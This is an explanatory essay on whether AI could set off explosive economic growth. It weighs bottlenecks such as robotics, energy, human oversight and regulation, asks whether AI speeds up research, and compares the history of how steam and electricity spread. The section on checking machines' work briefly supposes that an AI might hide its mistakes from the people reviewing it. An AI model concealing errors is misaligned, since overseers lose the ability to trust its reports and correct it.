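Eventually machines do at least part of every bottleneck task. If there is no supplementary work, output is then

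Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is output per unit of computing power. People still add to output, but H is limited and Q isn't, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power and almost all income goes to the computers' owners. Supplementary work, if there is any, adds only a limited amount.

Growth doesn't explode in Restrepo's model because computing power grows at a rate fixed in advance, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's loop, higher output pays for more computers. Human work stops being a limit in both accounts, and the reasoning is sound if the premises hold. But Restrepo describes where the economy ends up without giving a date.

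### Slower progress in computing

In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could make up for slower progress in chips, although they too have theoretical limits. If neither chips nor algorithms improved, doubling computing power would double its cost.

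That would slow growth without necessarily stopping it, because machines that build machines can raise output even if the machines never improve. The problem is more serious before full automation. If using machines for a task costs 1,000 times as much as using a worker, and that cost hardly falls, people may keep doing the task for decades.

Thompson and colleagues also argue that some abilities could take many orders of magnitude more computing power. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules. The best AI score they could report was 16%, while people averaged 62%. This example is out of date, because ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported at the end of its 2025 contest that the best commercial model scored 37.6%, at $2.20 per task.

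### Services that people want from people

Some customers might insist on a human therapist or doctor. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, and doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. Thompson and colleagues reply that computing power can't make up for it in sport, where spectators value human struggle and achievement.

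Both points seem right. Patients mostly want to get better, whereas spectators want to watch a person compete. People still follow human chess tournaments, even though programs have been stronger than any human player for decades.

Thompson and colleagues don't expect this to stop growth. They show that output could grow indefinitely even if machines did only some tasks, as long as those tasks were enough for growth and the value of the others stayed finite. The other tasks, such as sport, would then be supplementary work.

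Human services could still reduce measured productivity growth, because statisticians weight each activity by how much people spend on it. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year in everything except these services, where it doesn't rise at all. Overall productivity then grows by 27% a year if the services take 10% of spending, but by only 3% if they take 90%.

However, the share of spending on services for which people prefer human workers would take a long time to rise that far. Erdil and Besiroglu think this preference would protect 5% to 10% of tasks. If these services start at 10% of spending and σ is 0.5, their share reaches 90% after about 33 years, by which time productivity in everything else has risen more than 6,000-fold.

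The share of spending that goes to human services could rise faster if people also want more of them as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that higher incomes shift spending towards health care, education and entertainment. But machines might provide much of the treatment, teaching and amusement that this spending pays for. Demand for human services is therefore unlikely to prevent a take-off, though it could eventually keep one from showing up in the statistics.

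### Robots and physical work

Physical work is a more serious potential bottleneck, because growth can't do without housing, food or energy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example with one cognitive and one physical task, each accounting for half of costs. The physical task takes 10 million times as much computing power as the cognitive one, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. In this example, machines can take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92.

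Most of that 80-year gap comes from the slow growth in computing power. If computing power grew as fast as the combined power of Nvidia's chips has recently, the gap would be 19 years. Bara's figure for physical work is also high. It implies that an hour of manual work takes nearly 300 times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the human brain performs in an hour.

Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing power can automate. If σ is 1, output would still grow, but only half as fast as computing power. If σ is below 1, growth would eventually slow further. But Bara assumes such tasks exist without identifying any. People do every physical job with a finite brain and body, so it is hard to see why a machine would need infinite computing power to do them.

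Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots mainly lack good control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. They have also used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. People with a simple two-fingered hook in place of a hand can farm and weld. If AI could do every remote job, it could presumably operate remote-controlled machines too.

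These examples show that crude hands are enough for a lot of skilled work. They are weaker evidence that robots will soon work quickly and reliably without an operator.

Robot production is growing fast from a very low base. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026. The true figure is uncertain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that, for the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted about 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

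Few of these robots replace workers yet. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, manufacturing for 13% and warehouses for 5%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300% in the first half of 2026* (Yang, 2026). The last two shares amount to about 4,000 robots in six months.

Some humanoid robots already work on production lines for car parts and consumer electronics, but many are still being tested. Even separating two pieces of fabric is difficult for them, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it (People's Daily Online, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

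First-half robot shipments were nearly four times as high as a year earlier. If makers ship about 50,000 robots in 2026 and the number keeps quadrupling every year, they would ship about 13 million in 2030. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and it depends on robots becoming useful for more than shows and research.

Once robots can do the work, their price is unlikely to keep them scarce. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even working only 40 hours a week at half a person's speed, it would do so in about a year. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

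AI might also raise physical output before robots are ready, by directing human workers. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a gain of about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. These factors are rough guesses, and the shift into manual work could happen only once. But they suggest that slow progress in robotics wouldn't keep physical output at today's level.

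### Checking machines' work and taking responsibility

When a machine does a task, someone may still have to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that this checking will become the main limit on growth. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. People can judge a chatbot's answer, an image or a few lines of code in seconds, which may be why these uses spread first. Checking a bridge design or a plan for a new hospital takes much longer.

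Automation could also reduce the number of people able to check AI's work. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over some of it. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because two systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

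Catalini and colleagues argue, against Restrepo, that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that consists of human oversight would hold growth back. But how much checking AI needs matters more than whether people do it. If checking made up 1% of the work and everyone moved into it, output could rise 100-fold even with σ at zero, which would mean growth of 12% a year for 40 years. If checking made up 20%, output could rise only fivefold, or about 4% a year over the same period.

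The amount of AI work that people can check isn't fixed. Tools could summarise what an AI system did, and experts could train on simulated cases. Some results are also easy to test, such as whether a program runs without crashing, and software can verify a formal mathematical proof. Checking is harder when mistakes take years to appear or when the AI might hide them. In such cases, using more computing power to check the work with AI may not help, because people would also have to trust the AI that did the checking.

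A company can take responsibility for its AI's work without having a person check every result, just as a carmaker guarantees cars it hasn't tested on every road. This requires money to cover losses and a legal system that allows it, but little human work. The need for checking will probably slow the use of AI most where mistakes are expensive and hard to detect. It would be a permanent limit only if nobody ever found a way to trust AI to do the checking.

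### Energy, minerals and land

Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's model leaves out scarce inputs that neither people nor computers can make, such as rare earth minerals. But machines can build mines and power stations, so for many of these inputs the limit is how fast supply can grow.

Binder estimates this from US government data on what each industry buys from every other. The calculation assumes that machines do all the work, factories use 2017 production methods and technology doesn't improve. The result is the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce its own machines, buildings and power supply. The table shows results from a longer version, *The AI industrial explosion*, for factories running at the high rates possible in an emergency.

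| What the calculation includes | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests all output | 11 months |
| Construction takes time, and mining and energy need more equipment | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Doubling every 2.2 years means growth of about 37% a year, but an economy could reach that rate only after shifting towards heavy industry. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These figures measure physical output, much of it machinery and factories, so living standards wouldn't necessarily rise at the same rate.

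The amount of electricity AI would need depends on how much computing it takes to match a worker. *The AI industrial explosion* assumes that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces about 130 workers. At that rate, 100 million digital workers would need around 9 gigawatts. If each needed 100 times as much computing, which is near the top of the plausible range, they would need over 900 gigawatts, nearly twice the average output of all US power stations. Electricity could therefore be a minor cost, or it could be the main obstacle, at least until chips and software became more efficient.

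Advanced chips could be a separate bottleneck. Some readers of *The AI industrial explosion* argued that chip production is too complex to double every year, however much firms spend on it. Binder replied that chips would be only a small part of the equipment in an automated economy, which could afford to spend much more on them. Over a few months, a shortage can disrupt production even when the missing part is a small share of costs, as happened after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, but over several years firms have time to build more chip factories.

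Minerals become more expensive to extract long before they run out. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have a small effect on growth. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, the ore might contain 0.15%, and mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as it does now.

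At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore. But manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

Oil would run short sooner, because making the machines and buildings for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder expects that without fossil fuels, output would take closer to two years than one to double, before allowing for consumption. That may be optimistic if the economy relies on solar power. When a reader objected that four hours of battery storage wouldn't make solar power reliable, Binder agreed and noted that batteries can be expensive.

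Machines can't make more land, but natural resources as a whole earn less than 5% of income. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between these resources and everything else is 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold while their supply stayed fixed. If all other inputs doubled every 2.2 years, output would rise tenfold in about nine years, then slow as it approached that limit. With σ at 0.3, output could rise at most 3.6-fold.

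These figures probably understate what is possible over several decades, because people can build upwards, grow more food on each hectare and put solar panels in deserts, all of which would raise σ. Land and other natural limits could eventually end an explosion, but probably only after output had risen several times over.

### Law, licensing and permits

A machine may be able to build a power station long before anyone lets it. Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, argued in 2023 that AI might change everything except the economy, because rules and politics hold back the largest industries:

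- **Housing:** Local limits on land use are the main cause of high prices in large cities.
- **Energy:** New power plants, pipelines and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
- **Transport:** Governments have protected jobs on freight trains, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.
- **Health care:** The cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which Dourado attributes mostly to dysfunction in the industry.

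These four industries make up more than a third of US GDP, according to The Gradient. Media, where Dourado expected AI to have the largest effect, makes up perhaps 2% of world GDP.

Suppose productivity stays flat in a third of the economy and rises by 10% a year in the rest. Overall productivity grows by 6.7% a year at first. If σ is 0.5, the flat industries' share of spending rises to 56% after 20 years and 77% after 40, which slows overall growth to 4.4% and then 2.3%. Regulation could therefore reduce a take-off to ordinary growth within a few decades, even if AI kept improving.

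The faster the rest of the economy grows, the larger the regulated industries' share of spending becomes, which should make regulation matter more. In an online discussion of Dourado's essay, one reader argued instead that excessive regulation matters when GDP grows by 2% or 3% but probably not when it grows by 20% or 30%. That may be right politically, because faster growth elsewhere also makes restrictive rules more costly.

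Binder bases that argument on competition. If one US state banned robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might soon have a much larger industrial base. A reader of Dourado's essay similarly expected the United States to remove the obstacles to new energy supply or lose its economic lead to China. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which summarises an interview with Binder, adds that output could double about every year even under heavy regulation. That may be true if the rules only raise costs, since the 2017 data already include the cost of complying with the rules at the time, but it can't be true if they prevent building altogether.

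Competition strongly affects factories, because they can move and sell their products elsewhere. It has much less effect on housing and most medical care, because a flat in Texas is no substitute for one in San Francisco and most patients want a doctor nearby.

Rules can stay in place even when changing them would bring large gains. Allowing more building in expensive cities would have brought large benefits for decades, but current property owners have more influence over local rules than people who would like to move there. The Gradient gives the example of the London Underground, where drivers earned nearly twice the national median wage even though the technology to replace at least part of their work had existed for decades.

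AI could affect these disputes too. It can write a thousand-page objection to a building project in minutes, but it can also write letters of support or help officials review applications faster. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Which limits could stop growth

| Candidate | Cost share today | Can machines supply more of it? | Likely effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 3% of US business income | Yes | Delay |
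| Services that people want from people | Perhaps 5% to 10% of tasks | No | Lower measured growth, after very large gains |
| Physical work | About a third of income | Probably | Delay, possibly of decades |
| Checking AI's work | Unknown | Partly | Delay, longest where mistakes are hard to detect |
| Minerals | About 1% of output | Yes, at rising cost | Slower growth |
| Land and other natural resources | Less than 5% of income | Not land itself | A final limit, probably after output has risen several times over |
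| Legal permission | Over a third of US GDP | No | Ordinary growth for as long as strict rules remain |

Land is the only one of these possible bottlenecks that growth needs and machines could never supply. Legal restrictions could also limit growth for decades, but governments can change them at any time. The other bottlenecks would mainly delay or slow growth.

Robots and regulation are the most important bottlenecks for a take-off in the next few decades, because both could limit output before the large gains arrive. Electricity and chips could add several years. These delays can overlap, since firms can build power stations while engineers improve robots and governments revise their rules. The total delay would then be closer to the longest delay than to the sum of them all. But if governments waited until robots had been shown to work before changing any rules, the delays from robots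 and regulation would add together.

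## Whether AI can speed up research as a whole

Cheaper robots and easier permits would let an economy grow quickly for a while. But until machines can do every essential task, productivity can keep rising only if people and machines keep finding new ideas. AI already speeds up many research tasks, such as reading papers and writing code, but its effect on growth depends on how much sooner useful results arrive.

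### How much faster progress could become

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. In his model, people can do all of these tasks and machines can do some. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

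Suppose machines become λ times as good at the tasks they already do. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of

[1 − s(1 − 1/λ^(1 − σ))]^(−1/(1 − σ))

where s is machines' share of research spending and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Staff account for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Benjamin Jones sets s at one third. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. Machines that were 100 times as good would already deliver a twofold increase.

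Even a 2.25-fold speedup is probably too high an estimate for AI alone, because much of the spending on machines goes to buildings, materials and instruments. If AI covers half of the machine tasks, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast, even with infinitely good AI.

Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks from human researchers. The table shows by what factor, using Benjamin Jones's formula for this case and assuming that machines do half of all research tasks today.

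| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as good | Machines 100 times as good | Infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

However good AI is, it cannot bring a tenfold rise until it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. The required quality then falls quickly, from roughly 100 times that of today's machines at 60% of the tasks to about ten times at 80%. Benjamin Jones applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of geniuses would not bring a tenfold rise if most research tasks still needed a person.

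These multiples describe the initial jump, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. If AI made US research ten times faster and then stopped improving, TFP growth would at first rise from 1.2% to 12% a year. Assuming each 1% improvement in technology requires about 3% more research, as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth would fall back to about 3% after ten years and 2% after twenty, when TFP would be about 75% higher than on its old path. A lasting take-off would require AI to keep getting better at research.

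### How strongly research tasks hold each other back

A tenfold rise becomes possible once AI takes over 25% of human research tasks if σ is 0.7, but AI must take over 70% if σ is 0.3.

Benjamin Jones bases his value of 0.5 for σ mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how a research team's output varies with its members, across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their estimates of σ were below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. The study compared people, so it is indirect evidence about what happens when AI does part of the work.

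Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, also corresponds to a σ of 0.5. It applies when the steps of a job follow one another, so their times add up. Blekhman applies it to a research project in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If AI speeds up the work that takes 5% of the timeline by a factor of 100, the project finishes less than 5% sooner.

Benjamin Jones also gives an example from economics. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not improved nearly as much. The example supports a low σ only if inverting matrices was a large part of research to begin with. If it had taken up 1% of research effort, making it a billion times faster would have raised output by only 23%, even with σ at 1.

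A better reason to think σ is below 1 is that a failure in one critical step, such as a contaminated sample, can ruin a whole project. But this doesn't show whether σ is closer to 0.5 or 0.7, so the threshold of about half of human tasks is uncertain.

### The double bottleneck

Discoveries raise living standards through the economy, where weak links again limit the gains. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Slow research tasks hold back progress within a field, and industries with slow progress then take a growing share of spending.

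For example, suppose AI raises productivity growth from 1.2% to 12% a year in industries that account for half of spending, but not in the rest. Overall growth starts at 6.6%. If σ between the two halves is 0.5, growth falls to 4.1% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40, even if research in the fast half never slows. A lasting take-off therefore requires faster research in most large industries, including slow ones such as construction and health care.

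This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the two halves as separate. Progress in one field often helps another, as when chemists use better software or builders use better materials. Davidson and colleagues' model includes such links, which are one reason it produces an explosion so easily.

A much smaller acceleration would still matter if it lasted. Benjamin Jones calculates that growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would raise living standards about 50-fold over 150 years. At 1.8%, they would rise about 15-fold.

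### Dividing research among millions of workers

In Benjamin Jones's model, doubling the research budget doubles the initial pace of progress. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, doubts that any such rule can hold without limit. Two identical factories produce twice as many cars, but two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore adds a limit:

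effective research = the smaller of research effort and the amount of effort that researchers can usefully divide up

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. A good enough simulation would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

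AI research faces the same problem, because a training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more runs but don't shorten each one. A million AIs doing research would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

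The effect on growth depends on how quickly the capacity to divide up research improves. If it keeps pace with research effort, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support steady growth, automating research raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

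Nobody has measured which of these is true. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents stop helping. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy starts with the others' knowledge and can read all their notes, and this could produce a large one-off gain. AI could also speed up research by choosing better ideas, even with no more researchers. Trammell's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust precise dates for an explosion, but it is not yet evidence that research will be slow.

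### Computing power for AI research

AI that improves AI is the most direct route to a research explosion, since the work happens on computers. But AI developers still have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of computing power. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power is below 1, a shortage of chips could limit progress even with millions of AI researchers.

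*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased computing power per employee enough to give an estimate of 2.58. At that value, more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

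However, the companies' largest models also grew, so near-full-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated σ at about zero. If that estimate is right, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that each company used one third as much computing for research as for training its models, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the estimate near zero especially unreliable.

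Progress depends in practice on how much researchers can learn from small experiments and how well they choose the large ones. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, and its results suggest that more capable models get much more progress out of the same computing power. When an existing forecasting model used the paper's estimate of this effect, better choices alone led to a self-sustaining acceleration in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result rests on the assumptions that the recent trend continues and that the parts of good judgement the test doesn't cover improve in a similar way.

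Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. For that to happen in Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to take over more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans become bottlenecks. It also has to do more work per chip, because otherwise the fixed supply of computing power is spread more thinly as more tasks are automated.

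Each kind of improvement must outpace the growth in research effort that produces it. In recent years, research staff at the leading companies have grown by 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.4-fold. The work that AI gets out of each chip has grown by 0.92, so the first ratio is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

This is barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding ratio for AI taking over tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold. Tadepalli derives this second ratio from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On his assumptions, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needs a person. That seems high, because tasks can be hard for AI for reasons other than their length.

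Tadepalli found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs. He warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends mainly on how fast AI's efficiency improves, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. With a fixed supply of chips, including it could only make an acceleration harder to achieve, but the actual supply is growing quickly.

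### Mathematical proofs and physics calculations

AI's results in 2026 make these models easier to judge. The most impressive are in mathematics. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns how connected clusters form in random networks. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics. AI can therefore complete a whole piece of research, including its hardest step, once someone has stated the question precisely.

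*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Most would take a world expert in the right specialty about a day or less, but physicists from other specialties would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 without hints, at an average cost of less than $3. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong and then found the mistake in the expert's solution. Without internet access, it still solved 46.

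The problems mostly required applying known methods to a new case, and each had a single answer to check. Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics on their own. Physicists have to build a theory, decide which questions to ask about it and turn those questions into calculations. In the researchers' experience, agents tend to propose problems that physicists find uninteresting and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard.

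This fits Benjamin Jones's account well. Calculation now takes almost no effort, and physics depends more on the tasks around it. But those tasks are also intellectual work, and Chandra and colleagues don't claim that AI will remain bad at them. A better model could end a shortage of good judgement, but not a shortage of telescopes.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this amounts to about 17% more time. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's work. A scientist who spends exactly a quarter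 of it on checking is left with about 13% more time.

The survey also suggests that the gains haven't reached the later stages of research. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to those stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. One would expect this pattern if research tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

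A growing backlog could also mean that AI produces many ideas that aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't assess the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected many were worth considering. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and recruitment through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

OpenAI's data on 1,819 academic scientists also support this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were unlikely to be sceptical of AI.

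Publications have increased much more than the time savings would suggest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Some of that difference probably existed before they used AI, since productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. The range of topics also narrowed by 4.6%.

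About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Bazzichi and colleagues model how competition could have the same effect on companies. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps rivals replace an invention sooner, so a risky breakthrough is profitable for less time. When AI does enough of the research, companies turn to smaller and safer improvements. Counting papers or inventions would then overstate how much faster knowledge is growing.

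### From proofs to drug trials

AI's effect on a field depends largely on how researchers test an idea. In mathematics and software, a computer can check the result, so AI can propose an answer, find any mistakes and try again without a physical experiment. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in such fields if AI becomes good enough, because nearly all the work is thinking.

AI research belongs only partly to this group, since its larger experiments can take a lot of time and computing power. Chemistry and biology depend on physical experiments, and even perfect automation wouldn't remove the wait for cells to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes automated laboratories as expensive, at an early stage and suited only to some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with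 animals is much harder to automate.

Drug trials are an extreme case because researchers must wait for a disease to respond or side effects to appear. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with two years of analysis and design and ten years of laboratory work and trials. If AI made the analysis and design 100 times faster, development would still take just over ten years.

AI can speed up research without shortening experiments if it chooses better candidates to test. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates himself, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to measure how much better AI is at choosing, and a drug that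 works on cells may still fail in patients.

The effect could be large if the pattern held more widely. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, doubling that rate would yield twice as many treatments from the same number of trials, and perfectly predicting which drugs will succeed would yield ten times as many. To come close to that limit, AI would have to predict how a drug affects a whole human body, and much of the data it would need to learn from comes from trials.

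## How fast steam, electricity and computers spread

A discovery raises productivity only once people use it. For the most important technologies of the past two centuries, that took decades, and the delay had four parts. Inventors had to get the technology into productive use. It then had to spread to half of its possible users. Those users needed more time to use it intensively, often because they had to reorganise their work. Finally, the gains had to become large enough to show up in national productivity figures. These intervals can overlap, and a technology that enters use and spreads quickly can still take a long time to be used intensively or to affect the national figures.

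### Steam engines and cheap water power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Mines already used Thomas Newcomen's less efficient engine, so steam power had a use from the start, but it spread slowly. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that in 1800 steam supplied less than a third as much power in Britain as water did. Steam matched water only in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water, but mining and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

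To estimate how much steam added to productivity, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth into the contributions of different inputs and technologies. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and steam engines in factories and mines earned 1.2% of national income. The additional engines therefore raised labour productivity by

5.2% × 0.012 = 0.06% a year

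Steam power also became cheaper, which saved resources worth about 1.2% of GDP over the 20 years, or another 0.06% a year. The table also includes railways, which Crafts treats in the same way.

| Period | Engines in factories and mines (points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
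| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam did almost nothing for British productivity growth during the first 60 years after Watt's patent. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years, and the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after the invention. The effect was still modest between 1830 and 1870, when steam accounted for roughly a quarter of British labour productivity growth of a little over 1% a year.

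About two thirds of the peak contribution came from railways, and the first major line opened only in 1830, so an economist who applied Hulten's theorem to steam's uses in 1800 would have missed most of its later value. The table leaves out wider benefits, such as larger factories and denser industrial towns. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 and may have been much more important afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect larger but no earlier.

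The main reason for the delay was cost. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. The early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned less but needed stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, adopted them early in the nineteenth century, while textile mills had to wait for a better boiler in the 1840s. The annual cost then fell to about £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

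A mill owner with a good waterwheel therefore had little reason to buy an engine in 1800 or 1830. The pattern was similar in the United States, where steam became cheaper than water power in most locations only in the 1850s and overtook it in the 1860s. Slow adoption in this case was a sensible response to an immature technology, and adoption sped up when the technology improved.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

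Electricity also had to become cheap, but manufacturers had to change their factories to get much out of it. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. That was ten years after engineers first ran a motor from a generator. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the share of machine-driving power in US factories that came from electric motors:

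| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Electricity came to supply half of all factory power about 35 years after factories first used it. The way factories used it changed just as slowly, as *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

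During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off any group they weren't using, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

The large gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on every machine. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. But manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, and without shafts and belts overhead they could install cranes and better lighting. They could also extend a factory without rebuilding its power system.

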